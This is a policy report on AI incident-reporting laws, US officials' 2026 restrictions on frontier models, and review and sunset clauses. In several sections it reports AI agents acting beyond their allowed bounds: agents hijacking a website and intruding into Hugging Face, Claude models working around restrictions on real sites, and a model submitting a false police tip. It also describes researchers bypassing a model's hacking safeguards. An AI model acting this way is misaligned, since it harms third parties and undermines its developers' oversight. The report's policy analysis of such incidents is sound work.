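The law's whistleblower protections retain part of a broader approach. They count unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident if it causes property damage, while a reportable incident requires death or injury. An engineer whose job includes handling a $10 million theft of weights could be protected as a whistleblower, though the company might not have to report the theft.

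The vetoed SB 1047 would have required a report even if no harm had occurred. The report would have been due within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model had acted autonomously in a way no user had requested. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the hack. That seems right if OpenAI's models met the bill's compute and cost tests, though OpenAI could have disputed how much the hack increased the risk.

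*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company had opposed the law. The request weakens the argument that a leading developer could not bear a broader law, although a cynic would point out that OpenAI gave up little by making it after a public embarrassment and an announced investigation.

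Two arguments for a narrow definition support excluding trivial events, but neither justifies excluding a successful attack on another company. Developers run enormous numbers of tests, and models misbehave in many of them, so a broad definition could bury the important reports, as Bommasani and colleagues warned. Newsom's office also told Mission Local that the legislature could update SB 53 as threats evolved.

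It is unclear how much a mandatory report would have achieved in July. OpenAI disclosed its role within days of Hugging Face's announcement, so the public knew before a 15-day deadline would have expired. A reporting duty matters more for events that a company would rather not mention. After the Hugging Face disclosures, Reuters tied OpenAI to a May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website. Nobody had disclosed that incident, and SB 53 didn't cover it.

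The state might have learned of the hack through another SB 53 requirement. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If a developer took the hack seriously in such an assessment, it would belong in the summary. But the developer decides what to assess and how to summarise it.

### The false police tip

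On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a series of smaller incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

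In one of these incidents, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

None of the reporting laws appears to have required Anthropic to tell a regulator. In California, the tip fails on almost every count:

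- **Size.** Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so Haiku 4.5 was probably below 10^26 FLOP.
- **Harm.** The tip injured nobody.
- **Deception.** The model misled the police, not its developer.

The RAISE Act uses the same definition, so it would lead to the same result if it were in force. Under European rules, a tip that went into a spam folder would not count as serious harm to anyone's health or property. A lawyer might argue that a false accusation infringes someone's fundamental rights, but the argument would be weak if nobody acted on the accusation.

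Suppose the tip had been more convincing, police had acted on it, and an innocent person had been hurt on 15 July. Suppose also that the company first learned of its model's role on 10 September. If the model is large enough for every law to apply, the injury counts as the result of a loss of control, and no further danger is imminent, the deadlines are as follows.

| Rule | Report due | Days after the injury |
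|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 13 September | 60 |
| California, 15 days | 25 September | 72 |
| EU code of practice, 15 days for serious harm to health | 25 September | 72 |
| EU code of practice, 10 days if the person died | 20 September | 67 |

The company could meet every reporting deadline even though it took 57 days to notice the incident. Cutting California's deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would bring the report forward by 12 days, while detecting the incident within a week would bring it forward by 50. Most of the argument over incident laws has been about the delay between detection and reporting, which is the shorter of the two.

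The reporting deadline could instead run from when the event occurs, but a company can't report an event it doesn't know about. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company that monitors its models badly discovers less and so has less to report. New York's "reasonable belief" standard helps a little because a company can't wait for certainty. But the company must still have learned the relevant facts, so the deadline probably never starts to run if nobody reads the logs.

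Existing laws deal with detection only indirectly. Under SB 53, a large developer's safety framework must cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so a company that promises daily checks of its agents' activity must carry them out. The AI Act requires providers to track and document serious incidents. Neither law sets a minimum standard for monitoring.

### Reports that lead to further duties

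A rule can require a company only to report an incident, or it can also require the company to address the danger. After a critical safety incident, California's SB 53 requires a developer only to file a report, which it may amend if it learns more. The law doesn't require the developer to investigate the cause, repair the model or stop using it.

Any further duty in California comes from the developer's own framework. Suppose one company's framework says it will suspend internal use of a model after a critical safety incident until an outside reviewer approves its return, while another's says senior staff will meet to discuss the incident. Identical accidents would then give the two companies different duties.

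New York's law works much the same way. The state can ask a court for an order as well as a fine, but only if a developer has broken the law, and an accident alone doesn't prove a violation. Gluck notes that New York's regulators have direct rulemaking authority, so they may be able to add detail on how developers should report. Illinois's independent audits, which begin in 2028, might also uncover a badly handled incident, but they take place every year whether or not anything has gone wrong.

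The EU's code of practice requires the most of providers after an incident. After the initial report, a provider must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If a serious incident gives reason to doubt the provider's case that the model's risks are acceptable, the provider must also revisit its risk assessment and update its report to the Commission. The code applies this to near misses as well, so an event like the Hugging Face intrusion could require a provider to reassess a model's risks even if lawyers disagreed about whether it was a "serious incident".

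Even the European duty is milder than what aviation regulators can impose after an incident. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and nobody died. The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded about 171 similar planes until their operators had inspected them. An incident on one aircraft had created a duty for every operator of the same type. No AI law has an automatic equivalent. Anthropic itself chose to suspend live internet access in its internal evaluations.

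However, if reporting an incident triggers heavy duties, such as automatically taking a valuable model out of use, the company has a strong reason to decide that an event doesn't qualify. This would matter less if outsiders could easily discover incidents themselves. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, but the Philadelphia police had no way to know that an AI model had written one of the tips in their spam folder.

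### How much goes unreported

In other fields, people don't report most incidents, even serious ones. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of bad reactions to medicines with the number reported. In the median study, 94 percent went unreported. Among studies of specific serious reactions, the median was 85 percent.

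Harms are more likely to be reported when they are severe and unusual. Rosenthal and Chen (1995) estimated that the American system for reporting vaccine reactions received reports of 72 percent of polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine, but less than 1 percent of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. By analogy, a regulator could expect to hear about an AI-assisted attack that killed people, but not about most of the smaller failures that might have warned of it.

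Much of the underreporting in hospitals comes from how staff define a reportable event. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (2012), in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that hospitals' own systems had recorded only 14 percent of the events that harmed patients. Staff had not thought of 62 percent of the events as something to report. The remaining 25 percent or so were events that staff usually reported but had missed this time. So about 70 percent of the missing reports were missing because staff didn't think the rules covered those events.

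California had the same problem with the Hugging Face intrusion. When a definition is unclear, some incidents go unreported even if everyone is honest, and a company that wants to protect its reputation has reason to interpret the definition in its own favour.

The medical percentages don't transfer directly to AI. Drug reactions depend on reports from many thousands of busy doctors, who often can't tell whether a drug caused a symptom. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and their systems can record nearly everything an agent does, so they should be able to report a much larger share of incidents. But they would be reporting problems with their own products, which doctors usually aren't. If developers reported only the median share for serious drug reactions, a year with 20 serious incidents would produce three reports.

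Aviation has had more success getting people to report events that hurt nobody. NASA runs a confidential system in which pilots, air traffic controllers and others report their own mistakes and near misses. It receives about 100,000 reports a year. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within 10 days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. The volume of reports shows that people will report harmless events in large numbers if doing so protects them, though nobody knows how many near misses go unreported.

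American aviation also requires some reports even when no harm occurs. Operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of certain dangerous events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. An equivalent rule for AI would name events like an agent leaving its test environment and entering an outsider's systems. It would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion without any debate about catastrophic risk. It might also have covered the Philadelphia tip, depending on whether submitting a form on a public website counts as entering a system.

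Copying NASA's protection from penalties would be harder. It shields individual pilots who could lose their licences for a mistake, whereas an AI developer is a company that may have profited from moving too fast. Giving the company immunity could excuse the carelessness that a reporting law should expose. Protecting employees who report is easier to justify. SB 53 already protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, provided they reasonably believe the danger is catastrophic or the company has broken the law. An engineer who knew about the police tip might have struggled to meet that test.

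California is only beginning to gather its own evidence. Ziosi et al.'s *Trust but Verify* says the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The Office of Emergency Services' first yearly summary may not settle the question. If it lists no critical safety incidents for 2026, readers won't be able to tell whether there were none, whether developers missed or withheld them, or whether the state did not count them, as with Hugging Face.

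## The United States government's 2026 interventions by official decision

In June 2026, federal officials restricted the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI without publishing any condition that the models had met. California's officials, by contrast, had a written definition to apply to the Hugging Face intrusion.

| Date | Step | Who decided | Legal power | Published condition | What the company had to do |
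|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | The president; the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models it covers | Presidential order, no new statute | None; officials were to set a threshold in secret | Nothing, but it may offer early access |
| 12 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | None | Get a licence before giving any foreign national access |
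| 26 June | Partial return of Mythos 5 | Lutnick | Same | None | Serve only approved organisations |
| 26 June | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | White House offices | None cited | None | Agree to start with customers the government had cleared |
| 30 June | End of the export controls | Lutnick | Same as 12 June | None | Keep three commitments |

### The June order

President Trump signed the order two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that may use it early.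 The government's access comes before the release to those partners, so the public may have to wait longer than 30 days. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, an earlier draft asked for up to 90 days, but companies argued that this would slow their releases.

The order leaves it to agencies to define a "covered frontier model". They must develop a classified way of testing how well models can hack, and decide what result makes a model covered. The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials. This is a capability threshold, but only the government knows where it is set. It also concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would presumably not be covered.

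### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the company received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Because the company couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, it switched both models off for everyone.

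The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But the letter gave no specific details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It cited a general risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The administration's explanation was that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

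*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, examines the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it tell a company that particular exports need a licence because they risk being diverted to military intelligence. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department may not have had this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

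Members of Congress asked in a letter of 18 June whether the department had followed the law's process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the rest. Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent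 of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it first released the model to a small group of customers. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had raised concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the customers' names to the government and received feedback on them. The government cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

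OpenAI's own capability threshold would not have stopped the release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that Sol, the strongest version, found bugs in two web browsers but did not produce a complete working attack by itself, so it stayed below the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. The company acknowledged that such tests can't capture every use of a model and gave this as one reason for a phased release, but said that government control over access should not become "the long-term default".

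The restriction applied only to customers, so OpenAI could still use the model internally. Sol took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, which began inside OpenAI, and vetting customers does not address dangers that start inside the company.

### The framework since August

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had read the framework, while open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was asking the government to publish it.

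The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents and soon received 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In early November the administration declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

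So the public still doesn't know what makes a model "covered". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes covered models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That description is the think tank's own and is broader than the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown in October what the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

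### The case for letting officials decide

The best argument for official discretion is speed. Lutnick's letter arrived three days after Anthropic released the models, and Anthropic complied the same day. Changing the European or Californian compute threshold takes far longer.

Officials also don't need a fixed number. They can name any model, including the frontier models that fall below the states' 10^26 FLOP line.

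This also makes the trigger hard to engineer around. Staying just under a compute threshold, or lowering a model's score on a known test, doesn't help much against officials who can consider any evidence they like, or against a classified benchmark that the developer has never seen. The developer can still lobby the officials, of course. It could also bring them a damaging report about a rival's model, which is a kind of gaming that a compute threshold doesn't allow. (Nothing public suggests that Amazon acted in bad faith, and it is now working with Anthropic on a common way to rate such bypasses.)

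Even critics accept that the government should have some power to restrict AI models. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

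It is doubtful that the June order averted much danger. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. The company also says that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which would weaken the case that there was an emergency.

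An official who acts within hours can't wait for such tests, so some of the alarms they act on will be false. One consequence in this case was that the people who were using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems lost access to it for two weeks.

### The case against

Companies can't plan for an unwritten condition. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, in which case the approval protected the company for three days.

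The voluntary framework helps a little by letting a developer ask in advance whether its model is covered. But the order doesn't limit any agency's existing legal powers or give anyone rights they can enforce in court. A developer could therefore give the government its full 30 days of access, release the model and still receive an export control letter the following week. Biden's order, by contrast, had a published threshold. By the end of June, some people in the industry were yearning for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

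Anthropic warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow flaw like Fable 5's, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. It is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would rate a bypass on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
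- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question. With a scale like this, officials would still make the decision, but companies would have some idea of what to expect.

Officials can also use their discretion selectively. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why the Commerce Department had singled out Anthropic's models, and noted speculation that the government was targeting the company.

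The treatment of OpenAI is some evidence against that theory. OpenAI had a contract to supply AI for the Defense Department's classified systems, and the government still restricted its model two weeks later. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order that threatened criminal penalties. The government may have treated Anthropic more harshly out of hostility, or because Fable 5 was already public and GPT-5.6 was not. The government has published no criteria, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

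Outsiders have an even harder time judging why officials did not act in other cases. The June letter did not cover GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, although both could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Officials may have examined these models and found no reason to worry, or they may never have looked. Also in June, the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI testing body to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). That removed one source outsiders could have used to compare models.

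Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the test questions would let developers train their models on them and might give attackers ideas. But without revealing any questions, the government could say how many models it has designated, how long reviews take and how a company can object. The European Commission's power to designate models, for example, comes with published criteria and a right to ask for a reassessment.

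### Whether this amounts to licensing

The administration denies that it has created a licensing system. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. In July, CNBC reported that the government was dictating which organisations could use the latest models (reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told the network that the government did not approve private companies' releases.

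The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. It says the export controls implicitly threatened every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was voluntary in name only. People with different politics have reached similar conclusions. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of a licensing regime because it is arbitrary and acts only after release.

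The administration is right about the order itself, which doesn't require developers to show the government anything. But the disclaimer covers only that section of the order, and export controls are a licensing power by design. "Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June, since one needed a licence and the other needed the government to clear its customers.

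The description is less accurate for developers that the government hasn't approached. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary framework could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria for covered models are too narrow. A formal licensing law would at least cover those developers and would have to set out how they apply for a license.

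## Review dates and sunset clauses

Lutnick's export controls lasted 18 days because the official who imposed them could also lift them. Legislatures move more slowly, so lawmakers who expect a rule to go out of date often include a review date or a sunset clause, which sets a date for the rule to end.

The two differ most when nobody acts. After a missed review, the rule stays as it was. Under a sunset clause, it lapses.

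### Who needs a majority

Suppose a legislature has 100 members and needs 60 votes to pass a bill. An existing law makes AI developers pay for outside audits. Of the members, 45 like the law, 30 would prefer lighter audits, and 25 want no law at all.

If the law has a review date, the review produces a report with recommendations. A bill for lighter audits would get at most 55 of the 60 votes it needs, so the audits continue unchanged. If the law has a sunset clause, its 45 supporters need 15 more votes to renew it. The 30 members in the middle can offer their votes in return for lighter audits, and the supporters will probably accept, because otherwise the law expires. The lighter law then passes with 75 votes, although nobody has changed their mind about audits.

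So a sunset clause weakens the bargaining position of whoever likes the existing rule, and that can include opponents of regulation. For example, if a law exempts developers from some duty until 2030, the developers need a majority to extend the exemption before the duty returns.

The case for sunset clauses is strongest when a legislature knows little about what it is regulating. Ziosi and colleagues write that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks. A temporary rule reduces the risk of entrenchment, and sceptics may vote for it when they would reject a permanent one. But companies have less reason to invest in complying with a rule that may expire.

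A sunset clause is also less useful when a rule is too weak. Members who want stricter audits can't credibly threaten to let the law lapse if they prefer weak audits to none. They still get a debate and a vote, which a review doesn't guarantee.

### The AI Act's review calendar

The AI Act relies on reviews. The European Commission's *Article 112*, on its website for the Act, sets out the calendar.

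| Due | What the Commission must review |
|---|---|
| Every year | The banned AI practices, and the listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | The powers and resources of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether to add new areas of high-risk use, the transparency rules and the system of supervision; separately, progress on standards for energy-efficient models |
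| 2 August 2028, then every three years | Voluntary codes of conduct for lower-risk systems |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement |

No entry in the Act's review schedule mentions the 10^25 FLOP presumption. The Commission has a separate duty to update it, but no deadline for doing so. The review of the whole Act, which would presumably cover the presumption, is not due until six years after lawmakers settled on the number. When France and Germany pressed for a change in 2025, they could not cite a missed deadline.

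A review under Article 112 does not by itself change the Act. The Commission can amend some parts, including the compute threshold and the list of high-risk uses, through a delegated act. To change others, such as the banned practices, it must propose a new law to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states.

Under the version of Article 97 in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a delegated act takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Either of them can extend that period by another three months. If the Commission sent them a new compute threshold on 1 February 2027, it could take effect in early May, or in early August with an extension. The two institutions can also end the wait sooner by both saying they won't object.

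Drafting can take much longer, even with a firm deadline, which the compute threshold lacks. EU law required the Commission to adopt scientific criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals in pesticides and similar products by December 2013. Sweden sued over the delay in the criteria for biocides, and in December 2015 an EU court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted those criteria in September 2017.

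The Commission's power to make delegated acts also has an end date. It runs for five years from 1 August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends. The power therefore continues by default, although the end date makes the provision look like a sunset clause.

### The first yearly review

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Commission published its first yearly review on 20 May 2026. That review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), draws on consultations from May to July 2025 and on 3,791 incidents in an OECD database. It covers incidents only up to 31 May 2025, almost a year before it was published.

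The Commission found that nearly half the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. It examined around 30 percent in detail. Most member states that took part thought it was too early to change the list of banned practices, because the bans had applied only since February 2025 and nobody could enforce them until August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems hadn't begun. The review was due before there was much to review, and its evidence was old by the time it was published, which is a general weakness of fixed dates.

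The review also shows how little the Commission can change alone. One member state and several other respondents worried about chatbots that offer emotional support or therapy. The Commission can add a high-risk use by delegated act only if the use belongs to one of eight listed areas, such as employment or border control, and is at least as risky as the uses already on the list. Most therapy chatbots don't fit any of these areas. Adding an area requires a new law, and the Commission doesn't have to consider whether to add one until August 2028. The Commission has promised to monitor the chatbots in the meantime.

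The review's clearest finding was that the existing bans didn't cover AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. The Commission noted a potential gap in the law, but the Parliament and the Council had already agreed to close it. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that the Council committed itself to the final text of the Digital Omnibus, including the new bans, on 13 May, a week before the review appeared.

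The Omnibus mentions that Article 112 keeps the list of bans under review, but it justifies the new bans by the spread of "nudification" apps since 2024. The scheduled review may have contributed to the negotiations, since the Commission took part in them, but it clearly wasn't needed to start them.

### How the Digital Omnibus moved the start dates

The Omnibus also shows that the date on which duties are supposed to begin can change. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are separate from its rules for general-purpose models. They apply to AI used for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The duties for sensitive uses were due to begin first, on 2 August 2026.

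| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the first duties would have begun. The official reason was that the technical standards companies needed were late, as were the national bodies meant to supervise them.

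When a law has a start date, those who want a delay need a majority to change it. If the Parliament and the Council had not agreed by 2 August, the duties would have applied. That gave supporters of the old date some leverage, which they may have used. It also put pressure on everyone to settle, because companies would otherwise have faced rules without the standards that explain how to follow them.

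The Commission had first proposed that the duties for listed uses start six months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. The lawmakers kept only the final date. A fixed date is easier to plan for, and it means the start of the rules doesn't depend on the Commission's judgement. However, it could leave companies in the same position in 2027 if the standards are late again.

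The delay will also have a lasting effect, because the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. Suppose a company begins selling a hiring tool in March 2027 and never changes it much. Under the old date, the tool would have had to comply from the day it went on sale. Now it may never have to, unless it is meant for public authorities, which have a separate deadline in 2030. The postponement therefore exempts most products launched during those 16 months for as long as their design stays roughly the same.

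### California's two reviews

California has a yearly review in SB 53 and, since September 2026, a faster one that Governor Newsom ordered after the summer's incidents.

| | Review required by SB 53 | Review ordered by Newsom |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 29 September 2025 | 18 September 2026 |
| Subject | Who and what counts as "frontier" | AI safety law more broadly, including which incidents developers must report |
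| Outside advice | Public comments, until 1 June 2026 | A group of national experts |
| Deadline | 1 January 2027 | 16 November 2026 |
| Time allowed | 15 months | 59 days |
| Published | No sign of it by early December 2026 | 18 November 2026 |

The Department of Technology's first report under SB 53 was not yet overdue in early December. But the department stopped taking public comments six weeks before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so commenters could not have discussed that attack or Anthropic's December disclosure about its models' training compute. The department can still consider both, since the law requires it to assess "recent evidence and developments".

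Even a prompt report wouldn't have fixed the problem that the intrusion exposed. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, which the legislature had guessed would go out of date first. The required review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which failed before the other three.

The law also gives the department criteria for a definition. Developers should be able to work out whether they are covered before they train or release a model, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the answer. The first two criteria favour compute over capability tests. The third is harder to satisfy with either, because outsiders know little about the compute behind recent Claude models. The department must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards,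 so it will have to consider Europe's figure of 10^25 at least indirectly.

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) began the second review. Newsom cited apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, and AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He asked for expert advice on outside auditors, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of reportable incidents "covering recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". His office named the experts five days later in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

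The report came out 61 days after the order and 125 days after Hugging Face's announcement. It recommends wider incident reporting, along with much larger changes. This unscheduled review addressed the right question and finished before the SB 53 review, though the comparison is a little unfair because a public consultation takes time and four expert advisers can meet whenever they like.

Scheduled reviews can still be useful. The order depended on a governor who wanted to act and on incidents embarrassing enough to make him do so. Newsom was also about to leave office, which gave him a reason to hurry. If a compute threshold slowly becomes less accurate, for example because frontier models fall below 10^26 FLOP one by one, there might never be that kind of pressure, but a yearly review could catch the problem.

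Neither review has changed a rule. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation from January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). For a law to take effect quickly, it needs a special route such as an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote of the legislature (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Without such a route, a new definition of an incident would apply from January 2028, almost a year and a half after the intrusion. Most of that time would be spent passing the law and waiting for it to take effect, so a quicker review would save only a few weeks or months.

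### AI rules with an expiry date

Sunset clauses are rarer in AI law, but Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act has one. The act took effect in May 2024 and was due to expire after a year. It required businesses to tell consumers they were dealing with generative AI if the consumers asked. People in licensed professions, such as doctors, had to say so without being asked. In 2025 the legislature moved the expiry date to July 2027 and limited the professionals' duty to high-risk conversations, such as those involving medical or financial advice.

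The voting example would predict this result, renewal in exchange for a lighter rule. The result is weak evidence, though, because Utah's lawmakers might have narrowed the duty anyway.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, combines a review with a sunset clause. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have to take part before releasing such a model, or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year.

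Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations. A company could renew a waiver up to four times, for a total of ten years. The programme would end after 12 years.

| | Risk Evaluation Act | SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|
| What expires | A duty on developers | Developers' exemptions from duties |
| When | After 7 years | After 2 years for each waiver, or 10 with renewals; the programme after 12 |
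| If Congress does nothing | Mandatory testing stops | The ordinary regulations apply again |
| Who would need a majority at the end | Supporters of testing | Supporters of waivers |

The SANDBOX Act has the more cautious default, because the older protections return if Congress does nothing. But the dates are so distant that the default may matter little. A company with a ten-year waiver could build its business around it and, when the waiver neared its end, would have employees and customers to help it lobby for an extension. The testing programme would have fewer defenders, because the companies that know it best would be paying for it.

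In 2025 the House of Representatives also passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. An expiry date evidently doesn't reassure people if the measure lasts long enough to cover everything they are worried about.

### How often scheduled reviews run late

American air pollution rules provide the best long record of scheduled reviews. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits for common pollutants at least every five years. The table lists the years since then in which the agency decided whether to change each health-based limit.

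| Pollutant | Final decisions | Years between them |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 1978, 2008, 2016 | 30, 8 |
| Ozone | 1979, 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015, 2020 | 14, 4, 11, 7, 5 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1985, 1994, 2011 | 9, 17 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 1985, 1996, 2010, 2018 | 11, 14, 8 |
| Fine and coarse particles | 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020, 2024 | 10, 9, 6, 8, 4 |
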